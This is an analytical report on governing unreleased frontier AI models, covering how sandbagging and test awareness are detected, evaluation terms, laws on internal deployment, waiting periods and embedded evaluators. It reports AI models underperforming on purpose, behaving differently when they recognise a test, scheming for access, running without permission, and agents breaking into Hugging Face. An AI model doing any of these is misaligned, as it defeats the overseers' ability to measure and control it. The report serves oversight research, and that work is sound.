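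There has been some progress in detecting sandbagging. An earlier paper, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), described adding small random changes to a model's weights and testing it again. Ordinary models got steadily worse as the changes grew, but sandbagging models often improved first. Jang and colleagues also detected sandbagging in their models with noise, and with monitors that read a model's reasoning or watched only its actions. They conclude that simple forms of sandbagging are detectable, which leaves open whether more sophisticated forms would be.

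*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews research showing that probes behave differently from model to model and are poor at recognising unfamiliar types of deception. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that its account of sandbagging could help auditors recover hidden abilities but could also help a bad actor make them harder to recover. An inspectorate may therefore have good reason to keep some of its methods secret, although companies would then find it harder to challenge the results.

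### Models that recognise a test

Models can sandbag selectively only if they can tell when someone is testing them, and in 2026 they often could. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and found substantial awareness of its situation, including reasoning about the test environment. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 more often mentioned being tested than Opus 4.7 or Mythos did. One of Anthropic's automated tools gave the opposite result, which the company believed was wrong. Counting such remarks is a poor way to measure test awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

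A model that recognises a test may behave worse in it than in real use. OpenAI compared how its models responded to warnings in both settings, and found that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made these models look worse than they were. They were still somewhat useful, because models that did better on them also tended to do better in real use. But OpenAI notes that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, so testers have to keep making their tests more realistic.

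These results concern behaviour rather than ability, but a capability limit depends on whether a model that recognises a test holds back its best work. Jang and colleagues looked for signs of this in frontier models that nobody had trained to underperform. Given enough information about their training, some models reasoned explicitly about suppressing their attempts, and did so more often when they picked up the information indirectly from their surroundings. The researchers judged that these models could already reason in this way but were not inclined to act on it. That is somewhat reassuring about 2026's models, but it is a poor basis for an agreement meant to last several years, because each round of training can change a model's inclinations.

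An absence of warning signs would not prove that a test result is reliable. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the problems. METR says it might worry more if later models showed far fewer problems, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

### Terms for an evaluation agreement

An agreement that caps models' test scores also has to specify how hard testers must try to get a high score, because otherwise whoever runs the test decides.

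An evaluation agreement needs to specify the company's own best tools and prompts, along with the version of the model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol both in its final form and in a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as good practice to check whether a low score reflects a refusal or deliberate underperformance instead of a lack of ability.

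Computing time needs its own rule. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against compute instead of one score. They also measure whether the curve has flattened by the end of the test:

remaining growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log10(2)

Under one definition, growth in a model's score is weak if it is below one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 61% with 50 million. Gaining one point from doubling the tokens is equivalent to gaining 1/log₁₀(2), or about 3.3 points, per tenfold increase, so the testers should carry on. An agreement could adopt this as a stopping rule, with a maximum budget for curves that never flatten. A flat curve would show only that more tokens don't help with that set-up.

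Thorough tests would be expensive, but a frontier company could afford them. Running 100 week-long tasks, with five attempts at each and a billion tokens per attempt, would take about 2×10^23 operations for a model with 200 billion active parameters. At 40% efficiency, 1,000 H100 chips could do this in about six days. Few independent testers have 1,000 spare chips, so the agreement should also specify who provides them.

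Testers also need the right to fine-tune the model, because this was the most effective method in AISI's exercise. They could do it themselves or supervise the company doing it. The agreement should cap the amount of fine-tuning, since unlimited training could teach a model new skills instead of revealing old ones. One per cent of the original training compute would be a natural cap, because most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed used less than that, and any developer could spare that much. For each dangerous skill, testers also need worked examples that the company hasn't seen.

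Even a careful test will miss something, so the limit that triggers action has to be lower than the level the parties fear. Davidson and colleagues proposed such a "safety buffer" in 2023. Suppose the parties don't want any model that could score 50% on Humanity's Last Exam. Given an average gain of 12 points from more computing time, a model that scores 38% with the usual test budget may already be able to score 50%. Some models gain much more than the average, so the trigger would have to be lower still.

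A wide margin prohibits many harmless models. The parties could make the margin depend on the quality of the test, so that a company that allows fine-tuning and pays for large budgets gets a narrower one. The company would then benefit from helping the testers find its model's full ability.

Finally, a passing score has to expire, because a better tool can suddenly make an old model more capable. AISI warned in July 2026 that underestimating agents matters more as people give them harder tasks and more autonomy. The agreement should require new tests at fixed intervals and whenever someone finds a clearly better elicitation method. One way to identify such a method is to run every new one on a few old models kept as references. If their scores jump, all the declared models need another test, including those a company has stored and never released.

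METR says its evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks each, so a company with five unreleased models could face months of retesting if a single team handled them one at a time. The agreement would have to specify whether staff may keep using the models during that time, and what happens to a model that passed last year but fails now. The company can stop using such a model internally, but can't recall it if it has already published the weights.

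## Whether rules and commitments cover unreleased models

Testers can examine a stored model only if someone has the right to ask for it, and most AI rules give nobody that right until the company offers the model to customers. Legal duties can begin when training starts, when training passes a threshold, when the company first uses the model internally, or when it releases the model, and a developer can do more before the duties apply if they begin later.

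In Europe and the United States, the most detailed duties still begin at release. California's law also covers internal use, but it relies on summaries that developers write themselves. None of the laws discussed here requires a company to get permission before training a model or using it internally.

### The start of training

MIRI's draft treaty would require written approval before any sizeable training run, which is the strictest rule of this kind. Existing laws and bills mostly use the start of training to define which companies they cover. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bill in Congress on catastrophic AI risk, applies to any company that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. California's SB 53 has a similar definition.

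A company can be covered for some time before it has to do anything. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A newly covered company would have 90 days to do this, or until a year after the bill became law, whichever was later. A 100-day training run that began on the day the company qualified would be nearly over when the 90 days ended.

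A voluntary commitment also mentions training. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment". An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

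This covers a model long before customers see it. But under the text that Republic World quotes, the reports go to the company's own board, and the text sets no capability level at which training must stop. It is also unclear whether "deployment" includes internal use. If it doesn't, the text would not cover the period between the end of training and release, when a company's researchers get the most out of an unreleased model.

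### Crossing a threshold

The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes the compute threshold for systemic risk, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission could therefore learn about a model before it exists.

Companies that sign the Act's voluntary Code of Practice take on more duties at this stage. They must have a safety framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission. They also agree to run lighter evaluations at points they define in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute or a stage of development. The full report is due before the model goes on the market.

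The duty to notify falls on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who places a model on the market or has a system in service under their own name. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that trained a model only for its own researchers could argue that it had no duty to notify. That argument would be harder to make for a model the company had planned to sell and then held back, because the notification deadline would normally have passed while the company still intended to sell it.

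The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting a training run into stages. But the official in charge could only raise the threshold, even though the bill requires that official to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. Under the bill as drafted, a company whose strongest models all stayed just below 10^26 FLOP would have no duties, and only Congress could change that.

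### Internal use

The EU AI Act is ambiguous about models that never leave the company. Its recitals are explanatory passages that guide interpretation but create no duties. According to one recital, the rules for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

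A company with a powerful research model could rely on the first passage, and a regulator could rely on the second. The regulator might also argue that internal work was essential to a product if, for example, the internal model had generated the product's training data. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, the Act is a weak basis for demanding information about a model like Anthropic's Model 2.

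SB 53 covers unreleased models more clearly. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so even a model that nobody is running can pose a risk under the law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publicly explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

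These summaries give a government regular but limited information about unreleased models. The law doesn't require companies to list the models, report their test scores or give inspectors access. It also exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so outsiders can't compare them with what a company discloses later. Three months is also a long gap between summaries. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company's partners did, and that whole period could fall within one gap.

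Companies also decide how much effort to put into legal filings. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He concludes that the company will submit one document for the law and another "for real" if necessary. The legal document may contain only what the company thinks the law demands, though having two documents isn't evidence of bad faith. Mowshowitz finds the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI very informative, but he still doesn't know how to write a requirement for such reports that a reluctant company couldn't easily game.

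New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Incident reports can reveal an unreleased model, but only after something has gone wrong.

The FRONTIER Act would go much further than either state. A large developer's framework would have to cover decisions on whether to "internally utilize" a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), these developers would also have to report catastrophic risk from internal use and undergo an independent audit every year. The largest of them would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce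 within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. This would be a real power over unreleased models, but the test for using it is narrow. The bill defines catastrophic risk by events, such as a cyberattack, the release of a weapon or a model's escape from control, that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that merely doubled the speed of a company's AI research would probably not meet that test, even if it brought a prohibited capability within reach.

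The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. If Congress displaces state laws before the federal auditors and test methods exist, there may be nobody overseeing these risks in the meantime. California, for example, could lose the summaries on internal use. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raises this timing problem with a similar proposal from OpenAI.

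In September, Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill, hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Release

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require a company to issue a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Both define deployment as making the model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Anthropic could therefore give Mythos Preview to outside testers without having to issue a report. Giving it to partners who used it to secure their own software would probably count as deployment.

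The June 2026 predecessor of the FRONTIER Act made the same division. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the draft's frameworks cover both internal and external deployment decisions, but the draft requires a report on an individual model only at deployment.

Anthropic's June proposal would require a system card even later, when a company deploys a model "for general access". For Mythos Preview's class of model, that would have been June, though Anthropic published a card in April. The proposal's six-monthly risk reports would cover riskier internal models, but a model could be several months old by the time a report appeared.

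Other proposals would require government testing just before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint also includes a mandatory government evaluation before release. Khan notes that the evaluators could not block the release, and that the company could release the model if the evaluators missed their deadline.

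The White House met AI companies in August 2026 to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the federal rulebook remained private. The public therefore can't tell whether the rulebook covers models that companies don't plan to release.

If a rule applies only when a model is released, a company can first use the model internally for months to write code, run experiments, produce training data and help build a successor. If the company never releases the model, the rule never applies. Heavy duties at release also give companies a small extra reason to keep a research model internal. The table compares the main rules and proposals.

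| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What developers must do before release | Power to stop internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Notify the Commission; signatories also write a framework and run lighter tests | Unclear for models that stay internal |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Explain how they manage risk from internal use; send the state regular summaries | None |
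| New York's RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Cover internal use in a framework; report risks; undergo audits | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Monitor models during training; use an outside evaluator | None |
| Anthropic's June framework | Proposal | Include riskier internal models in six-monthly reports | None for models that are only used internally |
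| Amodei's November plan | Proposal | Assess risks when training and internal use begin; wait before using a much stronger model for AI research | Yes, for unacceptable risk |

### The case for governing internal deployment

In 2025, Stix and colleagues argued that lawmakers' focus on the release of models left a serious blind spot. A company that automates its own AI research gains a lead, which it can use to automate more. It might then sell less access to its best models, since the computing power and the secrecy would be worth more to it than the revenue.

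Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes. In one, a company unknowingly gives its research to a "scheming" model, which covertly pursues its own goals and gains resources and access as it works. In the other, a company's capabilities grow so quickly out of public view that it accumulates power over democratic institutions before anyone notices. They acknowledged that they had little evidence on how companies used their internal systems. The events of 2026 support part of their argument, because Anthropic did build a research model that it did not intend to release, but both outcomes remain hypothetical.

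AI has been compared with other dangerous products, such as new pesticides, chemicals and biological agents. Rules for these often apply during research, requiring risk assessments and limiting who may handle the material. The comparison is useful because it shows that regulation before sale is ordinary. It is less helpful on measurement, since a laboratory usually knows which substance it has, while a developer may not know what its model can do.

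Stix and colleagues made five recommendations to companies:

- test for scheming, and put controls in place, before internal use;
- set rules for who may use an advanced internal model, and for what;
- create a team and a separate oversight board to supervise internal deployment;
- give selected staff and government agencies a system card before internal deployment;
- agree with governments on emergency plans.

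They suggested that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return for information about internal models.

Stix and colleagues also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts, and found that most used the word "deploy" in a way that could include internal use. That reading no longer works for SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, which use the word only for making a model available to third parties. Both instead cover internal use in separate provisions. Those provisions are easier to enforce than a disputed reading of "deploy", but any duty that mentions only deployment now clearly excludes internal models. The FRONTIER Act also defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, so a company could give an internal model much better tools without triggering a new transparency report.

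Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Khan describes audits and evaluations as a tollbooth for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. A size threshold can exempt most small companies, and the FRONTIER Act's duties on internal use apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For companies of that size, a safety assessment is a minor expense. Delay is a bigger problem for them, because a few weeks can be a large part of their lead.

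Trade secrecy is a better argument against publication than against confidential reporting. Competitors who read a detailed description of an unreleased model learn what is possible and perhaps how to do it. However, Khan warns that the exceptions for trade secrets and security in OpenAI's blueprint could cover almost anything. She suggests giving a regulator the unredacted version and appointing someone to settle disputes over redactions. Spies or hackers could then steal the information from the regulator as well as the company, so the regulator would need comparable security.

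The hardest objection to a blanket ban on internal use is that it would delay safety research. Researchers need access to a new model to study it, and the best model may also be the best assistant for designing safeguards. Exempting safety research would avoid the delay but leave part of the danger that Stix and colleagues describe, because a scheming model could do its damage while working as a safety researcher. Tight controls on what the model can access would help more than labeling a project as safety research.

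### Amodei's waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a federal law that would apply to AI models before release. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, frontier companies would have to assess their safeguards whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. An agency would also set capability thresholds that companies could not pass without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposes no numbers.

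This is a considerable change from Anthropic's June framework, which gave the government power to intervene in deployment. It also differs from a draft bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October. Tech Trenches reports that under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to convince a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Amodei's essay gives no bill text or sponsor for the new plan, so the draft may still be the better guide to what Anthropic expects Congress to pass.

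The new element is a limit on how fast companies can use AI to build AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop its next frontier models. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares this limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

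Anthropic has adopted a shorter version itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

A wait before staff can use a new model slows research by less than its length suggests, because they can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, a 14-day wait loses about three days' work at the old speed, and a 90-day wait loses 18. The loss grows if each new model is much better at research than the last, which is also when the wait matters most.

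The legal wait would restrict companies more if they finished new models often. If a company finished a better model every month, a 90-day wait would mean that its researchers always worked with a model about three months old. Anthropic's best internal model in November was two to five months ahead of its public ones, so a 90-day wait would remove much of that advantage for capabilities research.

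If a waiting period applies only to "much more capable" models, a company that improves its internal models a few index points at a time might never trigger it, even though the gains would add up. The law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period. The agency would still have to measure differences that may be smaller than the capability index's margin of error.

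Anthropic has also postponed its next pretraining run, which was due to begin in November, until January. It wants to use the delay of six weeks or more to work on security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports Amodei's statement that no security incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision. Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, and that Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

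That may be right about the next base model. But Anthropic can keep improving its training methods in the meantime, so a better run in January could make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Until then, duties that begin at release won't apply to those models.

### The dispute over checking them

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify any of this. The 14-day wait is as hard to check as the dates of the training run. The essay doesn't mention anyone who will monitor the wait, record which jobs used the new model or publish the results. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to end the delay and which projects count as safety work.

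The last of these is the hardest to fix. Suppose staff use a new model to build a tool that catches other models cheating during reinforcement learning. The tool makes those models safer, but it also makes their training more effective, because they stop learning useless tricks. A log could record that the new model worked on this project during the 14 days, but not whether the project deserved its exemption. Westover and Sheffield's rule counts doubtful cases as capabilities work, so it would cover this project, but it would also delay a useful safeguard.

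Amodei's answer relies on outside evaluators and legislation. Tech Trenches acknowledges that the November essay lets an evaluator judge the line between safety and capabilities work. In September, before Anthropic announced the wait, Amodei argued that evaluators inside a company could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it followed its stated practices, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also agrees that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and argues that the rules should therefore be mandatory.

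This is a reasonable answer about a future law, but it doesn't yet answer the objection to the current 14-day wait. To check that wait, an evaluator would need access to job records and permission to report a breach. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI with giving evaluators some access, but says concerns about intellectual property have kept the companies from giving the full access they promised.

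A mandatory wait would also shift trust from the company to the agency that enforces it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and keep competitors out. The FRONTIER Act provides some protection against misuse of its emergency power: orders expire, the government must justify them at a hearing, and companies can appeal to the courts. Amodei's longer and more routine waits would need similar protections, especially if an agency could extend them without finding an imminent danger.

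## Evaluators, records and staff inside a developer

If a company leaves its strongest model out of a report, an outside tester won't know to ask for it. People who work inside the company are more likely to know about it, because they hear which model their colleagues use for difficult work and may be able to read internal test results and see what the chips are being used for. In 2026 several developers gave outside assessors some of this information. The assessors learned a lot about unreleased models, but none of them could have shown that a company had disclosed its strongest one.

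### Written assurances and company reports

In 2025, assessors mostly had to take a developer's word for anything they couldn't test. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 that summer, it asked the company to confirm a checklist of statements about the model. METR's Lucas Sato later explained on LessWrong that no redaction had affected METR's conclusions, but that the published version left out the checklist's specific wording. Readers therefore couldn't see exactly what assurances OpenAI had given.

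METR got more information when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It read drafts with and without redactions and obtained non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

But a review of a company's report covers only what the report covers. On May 8, 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the conclusion about automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR thought the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. The criticism was useful, but the risk report covered models only up to Claude Opus 4.6. By the time the review was published, Anthropic's staff had been using the stronger Mythos Preview for more than ten weeks.

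### Four companies' best internal models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies rather than individual models. Between February 16 and March 16, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

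METR mainly wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't yet make such an operation hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also reports that the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement.

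METR tested both public and internal models, but its executive summary gives no figure for the gap between them. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore learned roughly how capable internal AI was that spring, but not which company had the most unreleased capability.

The answer could also change during the assessment. For example, Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview eight days into METR's four-week window. METR published its findings on May 19, nine weeks after the window closed, and warned that the risk would probably grow substantially within months. It thinks repeating the assessment periodically is much more promising than assessing one model at release.

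METR's terms for the Frontier Risk Report were better than those it had accepted before, and better than some it accepted afterwards. No company had a right to approve the text. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing.

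The companies kept control of their own information. Each could redact or anonymise anything non-public, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its information, and readers would not know it had ever taken part. METR says it offered this option partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. For similar reasons, it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

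METR could test only the models that each company presented as its best. The other information offered a partial check. To hide a stronger model, a company would also have had to make its account of staff use and recent progress match the weaker one, though METR relied on the company for that account as well.

### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

METR's next assessment looked much deeper into one company. From mid-August to late October 2026, it analysed data from Anthropic to find out whether the company's models were improving faster and whether AI was the cause. The material that thezvi lists from METR's report includes:

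- benchmark and index scores for internal models, with samples of the tasks;
- records of efficiency and model strength in pretraining and reinforcement learning;
- training compute in many areas of research;
- headcount, and estimates of how much progress was due to particular staff;
- surveys of how much AI helped each team;
- spending on running AI agents.

METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times. The interviews covered a broad range of topics that the two sides had set beforehand, but excluded particularly sensitive ones.

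The main result was that Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the new rate, a year's progress would previously have taken about 23 months, or 18 to 34 months across the interval. METR was more cautious in its overall judgement that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, and it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's team had some disagreements about these conclusions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

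Unreleased models provided the evidence that this was more than a single jump in the spring. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three that METR knew as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively, so METR had information about the newest within weeks of the end of its training.

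Models 2, 3 and 4 may be the three internal models on the company's December chart, each dated a few weeks after its training ended. But Model 2's reported index score looks too low for this to be right. Outsiders can't tell from the published figures, but an evaluator inside the company could ask.

According to ETV Bharat, METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated how much progress was accelerating. METR could not have learned this by testing released models.

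Staff interviews were less reliable as a measure of ability. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, about double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR found such reports hard to interpret, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In an experiment on early-2025 tools, now a historical result, METR (2025) found that software developers took 19% longer with AI although they believed it had made them faster. Staff can tell an assessor that a model exists and that colleagues prefer it, but the assessor needs a separate measurement of how good it is.

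METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which could redact anything in it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In response, METR could only tell readers how much access it had been given, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Its findings did depend on that material, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

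Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap". For anybody who wants to slow AI down, the roadmap concern is a fair reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't explain why a government or another trusted body shouldn't read the full report in confidence.

To hide a stronger model from METR, Anthropic would have had to consistently falsify or omit training compute, agent spending and test scores, and rely on the interviewees not to mention the model. This is much harder than leaving a model's name off a list. But Anthropic's staff collected much of the data for METR, and the company turned down a small number of requests. METR called its pipeline of information "relatively narrow". It was also measuring a rate of progress, and would have needed to ask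 different questions to search for concealed models.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as staff. Amodei proposed the idea in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same.

Anthropic announced its arrangement on October 15. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The arrangement is separate from the study of Anthropic's acceleration, which began earlier and had much looser redaction rules. The embedded team can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally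 privileged material and some details of model architecture.

METR may also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently at the largest banks. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

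This arrangement is more likely to expose a hidden model than any other that developers set up in 2026. A team that stays for months can notice a name in a log or a chat and follow it up. To hide a model from METR, Anthropic would have to hide it from its own risk assessors too, or give METR less access than they have. However, a company can confine a project to a small group. Evaluators with access like an ordinary employee's wouldn't know what every such group is doing, and that access wouldn't give them the authority to inspect every project.

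### What OpenAI's assessors can see

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first round of assessments. The table shows what each is to do, based mostly on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | A team of six for four months; two public reports |
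| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will publish some findings |

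None of these tasks includes listing all of OpenAI's models. METR, for example, will study the largest reinforcement learning run, but a model from a smaller run could be stronger if it began from a better base model. Transluce might find that an internal model was remarkably capable and be unable to tell the public. thezvi also points out that nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and considers this check the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

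Contact with staff is also limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

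Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish. For example, if an approved engineer mentioned a stronger model that Apollo had never seen, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The refusal would be a useful warning, though readers might not be able to tell what it was about.

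Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its security or intellectual property, and often approves individual members of the research teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In reply to such criticism, OpenAI says that nobody has set standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list.

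ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, but they don't provide the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. thezvi welcomes the four projects as a start but considers them a step back from that pledge, which seems right.

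### Too much material and too few people

Even with broad access, a few assessors can't read everything a frontier company produces. Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. They had six days on site, spread over three visits, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. This makes it a poor way to find a model that someone has deliberately hidden.

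Companies can reasonably worry about security too. METR's *Updates* record that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to several frontier companies would be an attractive target, but that risk better justifies making the evaluator work on company laptops than withholding information from it.

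METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Without their cooperation, it would have little to assess. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned OpenAI down (The Information, relayed by thezvi).

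### Levels of audit assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels and set out what an audit at each level could and couldn't detect. This helps show how much an auditor would need to see before ruling out a hidden model. They made their readiness estimates in January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume significant investment soon afterwards.

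| Level | Length | Typical access | Could it detect an undisclosed training run? | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Models through an interface, some company information | No | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Internal documents, sampled logs, compute records, staff interviews | No | Early to mid-2026 |
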